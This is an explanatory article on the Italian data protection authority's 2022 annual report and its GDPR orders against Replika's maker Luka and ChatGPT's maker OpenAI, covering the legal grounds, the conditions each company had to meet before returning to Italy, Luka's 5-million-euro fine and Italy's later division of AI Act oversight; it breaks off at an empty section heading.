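# The Italian data protection authority's annual report for 2022 and its orders against ChatGPT and Replika

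## The annual report and its position on generative AI

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) is Italy's data protection authority. It is an independent body that began work in 1997. A board of four members, including the president, takes its main decisions. The Garante answers complaints, inspects companies and public offices, gives opinions on draft laws, fines those who misuse personal data and reports to parliament once a year. Its report for 2022 came out in July 2023, a few months after it had ordered the makers of the chatbots Replika and ChatGPT to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's president, the law professor Pasquale Stanzione, presented the report in a speech and defended both orders as evidence that data protection law can steer generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other material on request.

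Article 154 of Italy's data protection code requires the authority to produce an annual report. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, puts a similar duty on every national data protection authority. Parliament elects the Italian authority's board members, and no minister can instruct or overrule them, so the law requires them to report on how they use that independence.

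### What the Garante can order

A few terms from the GDPR are central to the two chatbot cases. *Personal data* means any information about an identified or identifiable living person. This includes a chat log tied to a user account, or a sentence about a named person in the text that a company gathers to train a language model. *Processing* is anything a company does with such data, including collecting it, storing it and training a model on it. The *controller* is the company or body that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for that processing.

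A controller needs a *legal basis*, one of the six grounds in Article 6. For a chatbot, the realistic options are the user's consent, a contract with the user, and the company's legitimate interest, which it has to weigh against the interests of the people concerned. The controller also has to tell people in clear language what it does with their data, why, and on what basis. This duty of transparency also covers people who have never used the service but whose data the company took from elsewhere, such as the open web.

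When the Garante suspects a breach, it can investigate before deciding, which may take a year or more. Under Article 58(2)(f) it can also act sooner by ordering a *temporary limitation*, which requires the controller to stop certain processing during the investigation. Such an order is neither a fine nor a final finding that the company broke the law, but its effect can be drastic, because a chatbot barred from processing the data of people in Italy cannot serve them.

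The board normally takes these decisions together. In cases too urgent to wait for a meeting, the Garante's internal rules (regulation no. 1 of 2000) let the president sign an order alone. The order takes effect at once but lapses retroactively unless the board ratifies it within 30 days. Stanzione used this procedure against both chatbots. It is fast, but it lets one person take a service off a national market for some weeks before any colleague has voted. The first check on the president comes from inside the same authority, and a company that wants an outside check has to go to court.

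### Two texts under one name

People use the name "annual report 2022" for two different texts, and confusing them leads to mistakes about what the Garante told parliament. The Garante's *Relazione annuale 2022* (2023) is a written report of more than 200 pages that covers the calendar year 2022 and reached the Senate on 24 July 2023. Stanzione's *Il potere dell'innovazione e la solitudine digitale* (2023) ("The power of innovation and digital loneliness") is a speech of 6 July 2023 that also discusses the events of that spring. The speech mentions both chatbot orders, which date from early 2023, but the written report's introduction and AI chapter do not.

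*A Little Privacy*, a summary from the Italian foundation Mondo Digitale, reports that in 2022 the board took 442 decisions and the Garante imposed 317 corrective measures and fines. It puts the fines at about 9.5 million euros. Stanzione also gave the figure of 317 in his speech.

The AI chapter of the written report is four pages long, and much of it covers rules that were not yet final. The most important was the draft EU AI Act, on which the member states' governments had agreed a common position in December 2022. By its own account, the Garante had handled few AI cases. It had examined the Bank of Italy's plan to use AI in handling complaints and taken action against Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search engine from photographs on the web.

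The tax agency's case got the most space. The agency wanted to combine its register of financial accounts with its other databases and use machine-learning models to pick out likely tax evaders. In July 2022 the Garante warned of opaque development, errors and bias. It asked the agency to test the quality of the models and to record how far humans took part in decisions. Staff had to learn the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it, and remain free to override it. None of these cases involved a conversational system. ChatGPT reached the public only at the end of November 2022, so the chapter on that year's work unsurprisingly has no position on it.

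The introduction does describe one case in which the Garante acted urgently, as it would against the two chatbot makers in 2023. A social network was profiling users without their consent to personalise advertising. The GDPR's one-stop-shop rule gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment, in this case Ireland. The Garante avoided the rule by relying on an older EU directive on electronic communications, to which it does not apply. It did not need to do this with the chatbot makers because neither had an establishment in the EU at the time, and a company without one has to deal with each national authority separately.

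### The argument of the speech

Most of the speech covers other subjects, such as war, health records, wiretaps and nuisance calls. The passages on generative AI fill a few pages but form a connected argument.

Stanzione welcomed the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating, and told parliament that data protection law already provided essential safeguards against socially harmful AI. He named the ban on discriminatory use, the right to an explanation and the principle of proportionality. He gave ChatGPT as an example, saying that the Garante's intervention had made it possible to steer this form of generative AI in a direction compatible with protecting the person.

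The example of ChatGPT does not quite fit the list. Non-discrimination and the right to an explanation mainly help people subject to automated decisions, like the taxpayers in the tax agency's models, and ChatGPT does not normally make decisions about its users. Stanzione named different duties when he described what the Garante had demanded of the chatbot makers: transparency, lawful processing and age verification, which means checking a user's age without relying only on the user's word. His broader point mostly holds, since transparency and lawful processing were plainly required already. How much age checking the GDPR requires of companies is more debatable.

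Stanzione based the case for applying data protection law to machines that write text on the protection of persons. He called personal data "fragments of the self", which companies must not be free to exploit, and he equated protecting them with protecting freedom and dignity. This clearly explains why the right matters, but a chatbot maker's lawyer could accept all of it and still argue that the company has a legitimate interest in training on public text. Stanzione did not address that argument.

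Stanzione saw the greatest danger for minors, who understandably want to try everything, including things they are far from ready for. Replika's maker presented its product as a virtual friend that could improve the user's emotional wellbeing, and he thought such a friend could have a considerable psychological effect on a personality still in formation. Later in the speech he gave figures on children online, including 4,618 cases of grooming, abuse material and related offences that Italy's national centre against online child abuse had handled in a year. These cases involved human offenders and are not evidence about chatbots. He favoured age verification, if necessary through trusted third parties to avoid creating a register of minors. The Garante had already set up a joint working group with Agcom, the communications regulator, to promote a code of conduct on age verification.

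Here the argument moves to a different kind of harm. The effect of a virtual friend on a lonely thirteen-year-old depends on what the chatbot writes, and would be much the same if the company deleted every message within the hour. Data protection law addresses that harm only indirectly, through questions such as whether a child could validly agree to the service.

Stanzione argued that "digital loneliness", the phrase in the speech's title, makes all this worse. He introduced the idea with two crimes. In Naples a gang had filmed itself beating a twelve-year-old boy, and in Civitanova Marche passers-by had filmed a man's killing instead of stepping in. He then described people who believe they are connected but stand alone, almost defenceless, before a technological power that nobody can call to account. He considered this solitude a person's greatest vulnerability. Data protection law was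 meant to protect people in this position. For example, a public authority can bargain with a technology company over its privacy notice, which a single user cannot do.

Stanzione's argument ended with a defence against the charge of hostility to technology. He said that dialogue with the Garante does not "block" innovation but can turn it towards respect for people's rights, and that the ChatGPT case proved this. He added that the case had prompted a European task force. "Dialogue" is a generous word, since the Garante ordered OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, to stop before negotiating with it. The talks may have worked only because the order came first. This was hard to judge from a single case a few months old, and the speech gives no example of a company changing course without an order.

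### Who should supervise AI

In the written report, the Garante held that the powers of data protection authorities should extend to AI systems insofar as these process personal data. It regarded overseeing the use of personal data in AI, including training data, as a natural extension of its existing work. It relied on Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires an independent authority to oversee data protection. Its claim would not cover a system that inspects welds or forecasts rain.

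A year later, the EU had approved the AI Act, and each member state had to choose authorities to enforce it. In his speech of 3 July 2024, which the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2024) sent to parliament with its report for 2023, Stanzione proposed the Garante as Italy's authority for the Act because of its independence. He argued that AI affects fundamental rights everywhere, and that rights are a "frontier territory", a phrase he took from the political philosopher Norberto Bobbio, where majority rule reaches its limits. On this reasoning, a body close to the government of the day should not be responsible for protecting them.

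In his 2024 speech, Stanzione also fixed a weakness in the 2023 argument, whose list of safeguards had not covered training. He said that data protection law governs the core of AI, namely the processing of personal data for automated decisions and for training the algorithm, and would continue to do so after the AI Act. He again cited ChatGPT and Replika, and added Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

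Parliament instead gave the leading roles to AgID, the agency for digital Italy, and ACN, the national cybersecurity agency. It did so in Law no. 132 of 23 September 2025, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA*, a briefing by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, calls it the first comprehensive framework law on AI in any EU member state. On children, the law is closer to Stanzione's position. Those under 14 need the consent of a parent or guardian to use AI, while older minors can consent to the processing of their own data.

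There is a reasonable case for choosing the agencies. The AI Act is largely product-safety law: makers of high-risk systems must show that their products are accurate, robust and secure, and an authority checks what is on the market. This work is closer to a cybersecurity agency's expertise than to a privacy lawyer's, and many AI systems process no personal data. Independence matters most where the state itself uses AI on people, and the Act already provides for it there. Article 74(8) assigns high-risk systems in law enforcement, border management, justice and democratic processes to data protection authorities, or to another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The Garante received those areas. The remaining objection concerns all other areas, such as AI in hiring or schools, where people's rights are also at stake and the supervisor is an agency under the prime minister's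 office.

In its defence, the government emphasised ambition more than the choice of agency. On 10 June 2026 the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two implementing decrees that give AgID and ACN central roles, as Federica Meta (2026) reported in *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti*. Undersecretary Alfredo Mantovano called Italy the first nation with a comprehensive national law on AI and spoke of constant dialogue with the EU, according to Briotti (2026) in *Approvato decreto sull'Intelligenza artificiale*.

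By July 2026 Stanzione had stopped asking for the general role. Before two committees of the Chamber of Deputies, Stanzione, in *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, remarked only that giving it to the Garante would have simplified matters and cut administrative burdens. He had a point, since a company whose AI product processes personal data may now face one authority under the GDPR and another under the AI Act. What he wanted were repairs to the draft. The Garante had set these out in a formal opinion of 14 July, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), which was favourable on four conditions:

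- The Garante should have the power to issue guidelines in its own areas, as the other authorities could in theirs.
- Its existing procedure should govern the fines it imposes under the AI Act, including what happens to the money.
- The government should settle who bears liability when the Garante itself assesses whether a high-risk system conforms to the Act.
- The Garante should take part in the "sandbox", a supervised space where companies test AI systems, whenever a project processes personal data. The draft had left it out, contrary to the AI Act.

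Stanzione also complained that the draft brought no new funds, and he described a "dramatic" and growing disproportion between the Garante's few staff and its many tasks. This slightly weakens his older claim, because an authority that cannot staff its present duties is a doubtful candidate for supervising the whole AI market unless parliament funds it.

The government adopted the decree as no. 179 of 7 October 2026, and it took effect on 23 October. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, a commentary on a legal news site, describes the final division of responsibilities. AgID oversees the bodies that certify AI systems, ACN supervises the market in general, financial regulators cover banking and insurance, and the Garante has the areas listed in Article 74(8). Those areas are significant because the companion decree, no. 160 of 2026, allows the police to identify people biometrically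 in real time with judicial authorisation, as NT+ Diritto explains in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). In 2023 Stanzione was still saying that the AI Act would forbid facial recognition in public places.

As ordinary products, consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT and Replika belong to none of the areas in Article 74(8), so the Garante would still act against their makers under the GDPR, as it did in 2023.

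The Garante has continued to act against AI services since its orders against ChatGPT and Replika. In the press summary of its *Relazione sull'attività 2025*, presented on 2 July 2026, it reported 807 board decisions, 506 corrective measures and fines, and more than 37 million euros collected, with a board down to three members. It had restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. It had also imposed a temporary limitation on a company in the British Virgin Islands whose app, Clothoff, makes fake nude pictures from photographs of clothed people. It had separately warned users of Grok, ChatGPT and similar services who generate other people's voices or images without their consent.

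The legal position is the same one Stanzione took in 2023, but his talk of dialogue fits these cases less well. Negotiation can work only if the company wants to stay in the Italian market and can fix its product. An app that generates nude images of strangers cannot be made compatible with their rights, and the Garante issued an order against it.

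## The order against Replika and the fine on its maker

Replika is a companion chatbot from Luka Inc., a San Francisco company. It dates from 2017, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Users create a "virtual friend" to serve as a friend, romantic partner or mentor, and type or talk to it. Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve users' mood by helping them understand their feelings, calm anxiety, manage stress and look for love. The replies come from a large language model, a program that writes by predicting likely next words, and Luka refines the model with material from users' chats.

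On 2 February 2023 Stanzione used the Garante's urgent procedure to order Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The order took effect as soon as Luka received it. Ignoring it would have been a criminal offence under Italy's data protection code and grounds for a fine under the GDPR.

### The evidence behind the order

The case began with press reports. In the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Stanzione cited recent articles about tests of the app. The testers had found that it had no filter for children and gave replies wholly unsuited to a child's development. He also cited reviews in the two main app stores in which users complained of inappropriate sexual content.

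The Garante then made its own checks and found that new users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender to open an account. The app did not block users who said outright that they were minors, and the Garante considered its replies to them clearly at odds with the protection children are entitled to.

The reviews are weak evidence, since nobody knows how old the reviewers were. The finding about registration is much stronger, because anyone could repeat the check and the result did not depend on what the chatbot wrote that day. The order contains no estimate of how many children in Italy used Replika.

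Luka's age rules were also inconsistent. Both app stores rated the app for people over 17, but its terms of service barred only children under 13 and required a parent's permission for anyone under 18. Luka later told the Garante that the service was for adults only. It explained that 17+ was the highest rating Apple allowed, and that its privacy notice mentioned children under 13 because US law required it. This accounts for the rating and the notice, but not for the terms of service, which allowed teenagers to use the app with a parent's permission.

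### From a faulty notice to an unlawful service

The Garante's legal argument began with Luka's privacy notice, which had to meet the duty of transparency in Article 13 of the GDPR. The Garante held that the notice gave no information about the key elements of the processing, especially the use of children's data, so nobody could tell which legal basis Luka relied on for which operation.

The Garante ruled out a contract with the user as a legal basis for processing children's data. Under Italian law, minors cannot make a contract for a service like Replika, which involves handing over a substantial amount of personal data.

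From this the Garante concluded that Luka had breached five articles of the GDPR: 5 (general principles such as lawfulness and transparency), 6 (the need for a legal basis), 8 (children's consent to online services), 9 (sensitive data, for example about health or sex life) and 25 (data protection by design).

This argument has a gap, because a company that does not disclose its legal basis may still have one. The GDPR requires the controller to be able to prove that it complies, so an urgent order could reasonably treat the lack of disclosure as a bad sign, but a final decision needed more than that. The point about contracts is sound but applies only to minors, because adults can make contracts.

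The order also gives no separate reasoning on Articles 8 and 9. An argument under Article 9 would have been easy to make, since people tell a companion chatbot about their depression and their love lives. Luka replied that users give explicit consent by volunteering such details, which is doubtful. The Garante never ruled on that claim in this case because it left Article 9 out of the formal charges it brought a year later.

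The order covered every user in Italy, although the argument about contracts concerned only children. The Garante gave two reasons for this. Luka had no means of checking age, so it could not have told which users an order limited to minors applied to. The other breaches, such as the faulty notice, also affected adults. The order's breadth therefore does not reflect any finding that companion chatbots are bad for adults in general.

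### Emotional harm and data protection law

The Garante was worried about how Replika's replies might affect lonely or immature people. It noted that the features Luka advertised mainly affected a person's mood and thought this could increase the risks for vulnerable users, but every breach it listed concerned data.

A critic could object that the Garante was using data protection law against a harm that other laws should address. Even if Luka had published a perfect privacy notice in Italian and had a valid legal basis for all its data processing, its chatbot could still have drawn an unhappy nineteen-year-old into dependence on it. On this view, how a machine may talk to people is a matter for consumer protection, product safety or health law, whose authorities can judge the product's design directly.

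The GDPR gives the Garante broader grounds to act than this objection implies. Articles 24 and 25 require a company to choose safeguards based on the risks its processing poses to people's "rights and freedoms", which go well beyond privacy. Replika's replies also result from processing. Luka itself says that the model analyses a user's latest messages to generate the next response. If that response harms a child, the harm comes from processing the child's data.

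This answer works for children but much less well for adults. Data protection law can require a company to keep children out of an adult service, partly because that concerns whose data the company may collect. It can also require the company to be open with adults and to have a legal basis for using their data. But neither the 2023 order nor the later decision on the fine limits how affectionate or clinging a chatbot may be with an adult. In the later decision, the Garante mentioned cases of self-harm that the foreign press had linked to Replika, but it used them to show how serious the missing age checks were.

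Consumer law offers a more direct route. In January 2025 three American groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint against Replika with the US Federal Trade Commission. *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*, an article by the privacy lawyer Frederick Bingham for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the complaint. The groups alleged that the app's design deliberately fostered emotional dependence and that its marketing relied on fabricated testimonials and misrepresented research. These charges cover adults as well as children and could succeed even if Luka handled every message lawfully, but they are much harder to prove than the absence of an age check.

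### The conditions for Replika's return

Luka blocked access from Italy and twice asked the Garante to lift the order. After a hearing on 31 May 2023, it offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. It also proposed a free version and a paid one with romantic content, using the user's payment card as an extra age check.

On 22 June 2023 the board suspended the limitation on six conditions, which the Garante set out again in its later decision on the fine, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had to:

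- show all users in Italy an updated privacy notice before they registered and before they used the service;
- put an age gate on every registration page;
- add a "cooling-off period", so that a child whom the age gate had turned away could not simply enter a different date of birth;
- give users in Italy an easy way to object to the processing and to see, correct or delete their data;
- submit a plan for keeping out people under 18, possibly with software that analyses a user's language and blocks likely minors;
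- submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies so that the chatbot would not repeat them.

Luka had to meet the first four conditions by 28 July and submit the two plans fifteen days before Replika reopened in Italy. On 14 July it reported that it had met all six.

Only the condition on flagging dealt with what the chatbot writes, and it left users to decide what was inappropriate. The age gate was also a modest measure, since Luka's version asked for a date of birth but did not check it. The Garante agreed to let Replika return with this gate and a plan to improve it, although two weeks later Stanzione called in parliament for the stronger measure of age verification.

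### The fine of April 2025

The Garante continued its investigation after the suspension and sent Luka formal charges on 27 February 2024. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. The board decided the case on 10 April 2025. It judged Luka's conduct as of 2 February 2023, so later improvements could affect what Luka still had to fix but not whether it had broken the law.

The Garante found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its various operations, in breach of Articles 5(1)(a) and 6. In its notice, Luka said only in general terms that it processed data where this was necessary for the service, where users had consented, or where data protection law otherwise authorised it. Luka had told the Garante in May 2023 that it relied on contract for the conversations and on legitimate interest for developing the model. It also supplied an impact assessment that made the same distinction.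 But the assessment was undated, so it did not prove that Luka had chosen these legal bases before the order, and it lacked the reasoning needed to claim legitimate interest.

The Garante fined Luka for failing to choose and state its legal bases in time. It did not decide whether contract or legitimate interest would have been a valid basis.

The Garante also found breaches of the transparency rules in Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13. The privacy notice was available only in English. It did not distinguish between using data for chatting and using it for model development, did not make clear that the service was for adults, and gave no storage periods. A passage on automated decisions could make users think that Luka made such decisions about them, which Luka denied.

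The Garante's criticism of the notice's statements about the United States is less convincing. The Garante held that the notice could mislead users into believing that Luka transferred their data there. Luka did store the data on American servers, but maintained that collecting data directly from users is not a "transfer" in the GDPR's technical sense. If so, the notice could have misled users only about the legal term, not about where their data went.

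The last group of breaches, under Articles 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1), concerned age. Luka said its app already had an age gate before the order, but the Garante found no age check at registration or during use. It relied on the principle of data minimisation, under which a company may collect only the data it needs for its purpose. Since Luka said its purpose was to serve adults, any data it took from children was more than it needed. Luka could not use the lack of an agreed European standard for age verification as an excuse.

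The Garante dropped one charge, which concerned children's consent under Articles 6, 7 and 8. It reasoned that Luka did not offer Replika to minors and so did not have to identify a legal basis for processing their data. This is awkward because it lets a company avoid one duty towards the children who use its service by declaring that the service is not for them. The decision also does not revisit the 2022 terms, which allowed teenagers to use Replika with a parent's permission. The Garante kept the 2023 argument about contracts only in a weaker form, as a reason Luka should have checked whether its users were old enough to make one.

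By April 2025 Luka had corrected its statement of legal bases, but the Garante's technical checks showed that the age controls were still easy to defeat:

- A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one in the profile and keep using the service.
- The 24-hour cooling-off period did not work in a browser's private mode, where a user could register after a refusal by entering another email address, even an invented one.
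- The app reacted to signs of youth only if a user stated unambiguously that he or she was under 18, and then merely asked the user to confirm being an adult.

The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct these defects and the remaining faults in the notice. The published decision contains no new ban, despite the title of the IAPP article.

The Garante's press release *AI* (19 May 2025) and the European Data Protection Board's online summary *AI* both put the fine at 5 million euros. The Garante removed the calculation from the published decision, so it is hard to establish how it arrived at this sum. *Replika massively violates GDPR* (2025), an article by the consultancy 2B Advice, lists three aggravating factors: systematic disregard of basic requirements, the large number of people affected, including minors, and Replika's international reach. The published text neither confirms nor contradicts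 this list. The GDPR caps fines for breaches of this kind at 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The fine was large by Italian standards. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, lists it as the 16th largest of 543 in Italy. It was also more than thirty times the 158,000 euros that the Garante fined the maker of Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, in July 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* describes similar faults in that case, including poor information for users and problems with age checks and the protection of minors. The news agency's short report does not explain why that fine was so much smaller.

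### The inquiry into training

When it announced the fine, the Garante opened a separate inquiry into the whole life cycle of Replika's model. According to the press release, it asked Luka what kinds of data it had used, how it had assessed the risks and protected the data during development and training, and whether it had anonymised or pseudonymised them. The GDPR still applies to pseudonymised data, in which names and similar details have been replaced, because someone with the right additional information can trace them to a person. It does not apply to truly anonymous data.

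Luka had already described its method in May 2023. It collected users' reactions to replies, such as "love" or "offensive", and their ratings of a conversation as happy, neutral or sad. It added short snippets of the chats for context, removed names, addresses and other identifiers, and shuffled the snippets. Luka said that it therefore did not use personal data to develop the model.

Much therefore depends on whether the snippets are anonymous. People tell a confidant things that could identify them even without a name, such as a rare illness or a quarrel at a small workplace. Luka's position also seems inconsistent, because it claimed legitimate interest as the legal basis for this work, but a company that uses no personal data needs no legal basis. Luka could answer that it needs one to anonymize the chats. The Garante has not published a conclusion on any of this, and Digital Policy Alert's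 *Data Protection Authority investigation into Replika's data processing practices compliance with GDPR* lists the inquiry as under deliberation.

### The Dutch office and the court challenge

Luka also disputed the Garante's right to handle the case. In May 2023 it claimed to have a single EU establishment, in the Netherlands, where staff took part in decisions about data processing and the language model. If this was true, the one-stop-shop rule would have made the Dutch authority the lead regulator, and the Garante could not have decided the case alone.

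The Garante concluded that Luka had not shown that it had an establishment in the EU, so Italy could act alone. Luka had not given the name or registered office of a Dutch company and had supplied no documents. None of the versions of its privacy notice that the Garante examined mentioned the Netherlands, and its terms of service described a company incorporated in Delaware and operating in San Francisco.

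The Garante still had to show that the GDPR applied to Luka, which was based outside the EU. The GDPR applies to such a company if it offers its service to people in the EU. As proof, the Garante cited Luka's statement that it had blocked access from Italy. This shows that people in Italy had been able to use Replika, but not necessarily that Luka meant to offer it to them. Luka could not easily object, however, because it acknowledged having some users in Italy, and its claim to a Dutch establishment would itself have brought it under the GDPR.

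Luka has challenged the 2025 decision in court. In May 2026, a note on the Garante's press release still described the appeal as pending, and no ruling was publicly known in late 2026. If Luka could document that it had a Dutch establishment at the relevant time, the court would have to consider whether the Garante had the power to impose the fine.

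## The suspension of ChatGPT and the conditions for its return

The ChatGPT case also began with press reports. On 20 March 2023 some people opened ChatGPT and saw the titles of strangers' conversations instead of their own. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the fault to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored user data over shared connections. If a server cancelled one user's request before reading the answer, the answer stayed on the connection and could go to the next user. That morning OpenAI had made a change that caused many more cancellations.

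OpenAI reported that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI thought that very few strangers had seen them, since a stranger would have had to open a misdirected email or look up their own subscription during those hours. It fixed the bug and notified the users concerned.

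### The order of 30 March

Ten days after the bug, Stanzione signed order no. 112, using the urgent procedure as he had against Luka. It imposed a temporary limitation on OpenAI's processing of the data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four grounds:

- OpenAI gave no notice to users or to the other people whose data it collected.
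- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its model.
- ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
- OpenAI did not check ages, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over. Younger children could therefore receive answers unsuited to their development.

The Garante treated these as breaches of Articles 5, 6, 8, 13 and 25 of the GDPR and gave OpenAI 20 days to reply. The order went further than the one against Replika because it dealt with the training of the model, and so with people who had never used the service.

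The charge about the notice was overstated. Sapienza (2023), in *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale*, points out that OpenAI had a privacy policy and that a copy from the day before the order survives. The policy had obvious gaps on how OpenAI gathered its training data, and a person named on a web page could not tell from it whether OpenAI had used that page.

The charge about the legal basis was stronger, though OpenAI had a possible answer. Its policy already claimed a legitimate interest in developing and improving its services, and training a model is arguably part of that. Sapienza shows that OpenAI eventually made a small correction, adding the words "including when we train our models" to the sentence on legitimate interest.

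Inaccuracy was the hardest problem to fix. A language model only predicts words and has no file on each person that someone could look up and amend, so Sapienza considers false statements a structural defect that developers can reduce but not remove. A strict reading of the GDPR's accuracy principle might rule out any language model that writes about living people, but in April the Garante asked only for a way to have errors corrected or data erased.

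### OpenAI's block

The press widely described the order as a ban on ChatGPT. The jurist Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, objected that the Garante had limited data processing but had not blocked the service. OpenAI itself closed ChatGPT to users in Italy on 31 March.

The distinction is legally correct but made little practical difference, since OpenAI could hardly have kept the service open without processing what users typed. Sapienza calls the block the most logical response. It could also have been an attempt to put pressure on the Garante by making its decision unpopular, a suspicion he reports from critics such as the sociologist Antonio Casilli.

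However, the block did not match the order well. OpenAI kept its API available, which other companies use to build its models into their own products, so people in Italy could still use the models indirectly. Closing the website to Italian users also did not affect the data about people in Italy that OpenAI had already used for training, although the order covered "data subjects established in the Italian territory" whether or not they used ChatGPT. OpenAI could not easily have picked out their data from a huge body of text, and the Garante did not explain how it should.

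### The nine conditions

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet, and on 5 April its managers spoke to the Garante's board by video. OpenAI then wrote twice, promising to cooperate and asking the Garante to lift the limitation. The board ratified Stanzione's order on 8 April. Three days later it adopted order no. 114, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set nine conditions. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven, and the limitation would lapse as soon as it did.

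OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the conditions for ChatGPT's return and reopened the service in Italy the same day. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision on the case, sets out that reply.

| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI had done by 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it uses their data for training, and what rights they have | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages on training |
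| 2. Give people in Italy, including non-users, a tool to object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added an online form for European users, besides an email address |
| 3. Give them a tool to correct false output about themselves, or to have the data erased if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, but was still researching correction |
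| 4. Show the notice before registration, and to existing users when they return | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and registration pages, and in a window for existing users |
| 5. Stop relying on contract for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. If it chose legitimate interest, let users object to training on their data | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
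| 7. Add an age gate that turns away minors on the basis of the age they state | 30 April | Turned away under-13s, but let in those aged 13 to 17 who confirmed a parent's consent |
| 8. Submit a plan for age verification | 31 May, with the system starting by 30 September | Not yet due |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Not yet due |

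Condition 5 covered only users' data, such as their chats. For text from the open web, which contains data about far more people, the Garante required a notice and a right to object but did not rule on whether OpenAI could collect it. That was the most important question, since the Garante had stressed "above all" the lack of a legal basis for the mass collection of data when it announced the order of 30 March, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* reported. In May OpenAI told the Garante that it relied on legitimate interest for the web text as well.

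The right to object was also hard to use. According to a report carried by ThePrint, OpenAI's form asked for detailed personal information and for prompts as evidence that ChatGPT had processed the person's data. People who had never used ChatGPT, and did not want to, would first have to question it about themselves or get someone else to.

OpenAI did less on correction than condition 3 literally required, but it could use the condition's exception for technical impossibility. It warned users that the most likely words may not be the most accurate. People could report an error, and if OpenAI could not correct it, they could ask it to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's output. Removing a name from the output does not delete it from the training data, and the Garante did not specify in its order which of the two it meant by "erasure".

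The Garante let ChatGPT resume even though OpenAI's age gate was looser than condition 7. It had explained in its press release *ChatGPT* (12 April 2023) that new users would have to declare that they were over 18, but OpenAI admitted teenagers aged 13 and over who ticked a box about parental consent. The Garante's conditions were partly responsible, since condition 7 excluded all minors while condition 8 accepted those with parental consent.

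### What remained undone

The Garante was dissatisfied with OpenAI's information campaign. On 15 May OpenAI reported that the newspaper La Repubblica had interviewed its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and that OpenAI had bought space for educational material in La Repubblica and La Stampa. It had also made a web page and proposed making a video with the Garante. Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered messages on national radio and television. On 22 June the Garante replied that the plans for newspapers and television did not meet its expectations, and that OpenAI had not given it enough information to judge the plans for social media. It also refused to lend its logo.

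The dispute mattered because the campaign was meant to reach people who had never signed up for ChatGPT and would not see a notice on OpenAI's website. Without an effective campaign, most of them would not know they had a right to object.

Age verification moved slowly too. On 31 May OpenAI sent a list of options, including Italy's public digital identity system, credit card checks and verification by another company, and noted that Europe had no common position. The Garante replied that the choice was OpenAI's. On 29 September, one day before the system was due to start, OpenAI announced it had chosen the company Yoti, which would check ages without passing any data to OpenAI. Users could upload an identity document or let Yoti estimate their age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years. An estimate with that error cannot reliably distinguish a twelve-year-old from a thirteen-year-old,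 and OpenAI's terms set the minimum age at thirteen.

Both disputes returned in the Garante's final decision of November 2024.

### Criticism of the order and the Garante's replies

Critics objected that one man had stopped such a popular service. The board voted on the suspension on 8 April, but this met the objection only formally, because ChatGPT had already been closed in Italy for a week and talks were under way.

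They also complained that the order did not explain its urgency. Sapienza agrees that the reasons for acting so fast are unclear, though he thinks the rapid growth in ChatGPT's users could be one. The data breach, which the Garante mentioned when it announced the order, does not explain the urgency very well, because OpenAI had already fixed the bug and none of the four grounds concerned security. The order itself, translated in Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, mentions only media coverage of how ChatGPT worked. The lack of an age check is a better reason for haste, since more children might use the service each day it stayed open.

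The most serious criticism was that the order was disproportionate. Sapienza sets out the argument that the Garante knew little about a complex system and could first have asked OpenAI for an explanation, perhaps together with other European authorities. The Garante sent its first request for information on 4 April, five days after the order. OpenAI's quick response counts in the order's favour. Within four days the company had offered to meet, and within a month it had changed its service, but no one knows whether it would have acted as quickly in reply to a letter.

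Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called ChatGPT a work tool for many young people, companies and start-ups, and feared that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe.

The Garante's replies were fairly general. It said it did not want to hamper AI development but that companies had to follow the EU's data protection rules, according to Fortune (2023). When ChatGPT returned, the Garante welcomed OpenAI's steps to combine technological progress with people's rights. It did not answer the point about urgency.

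### The European task force

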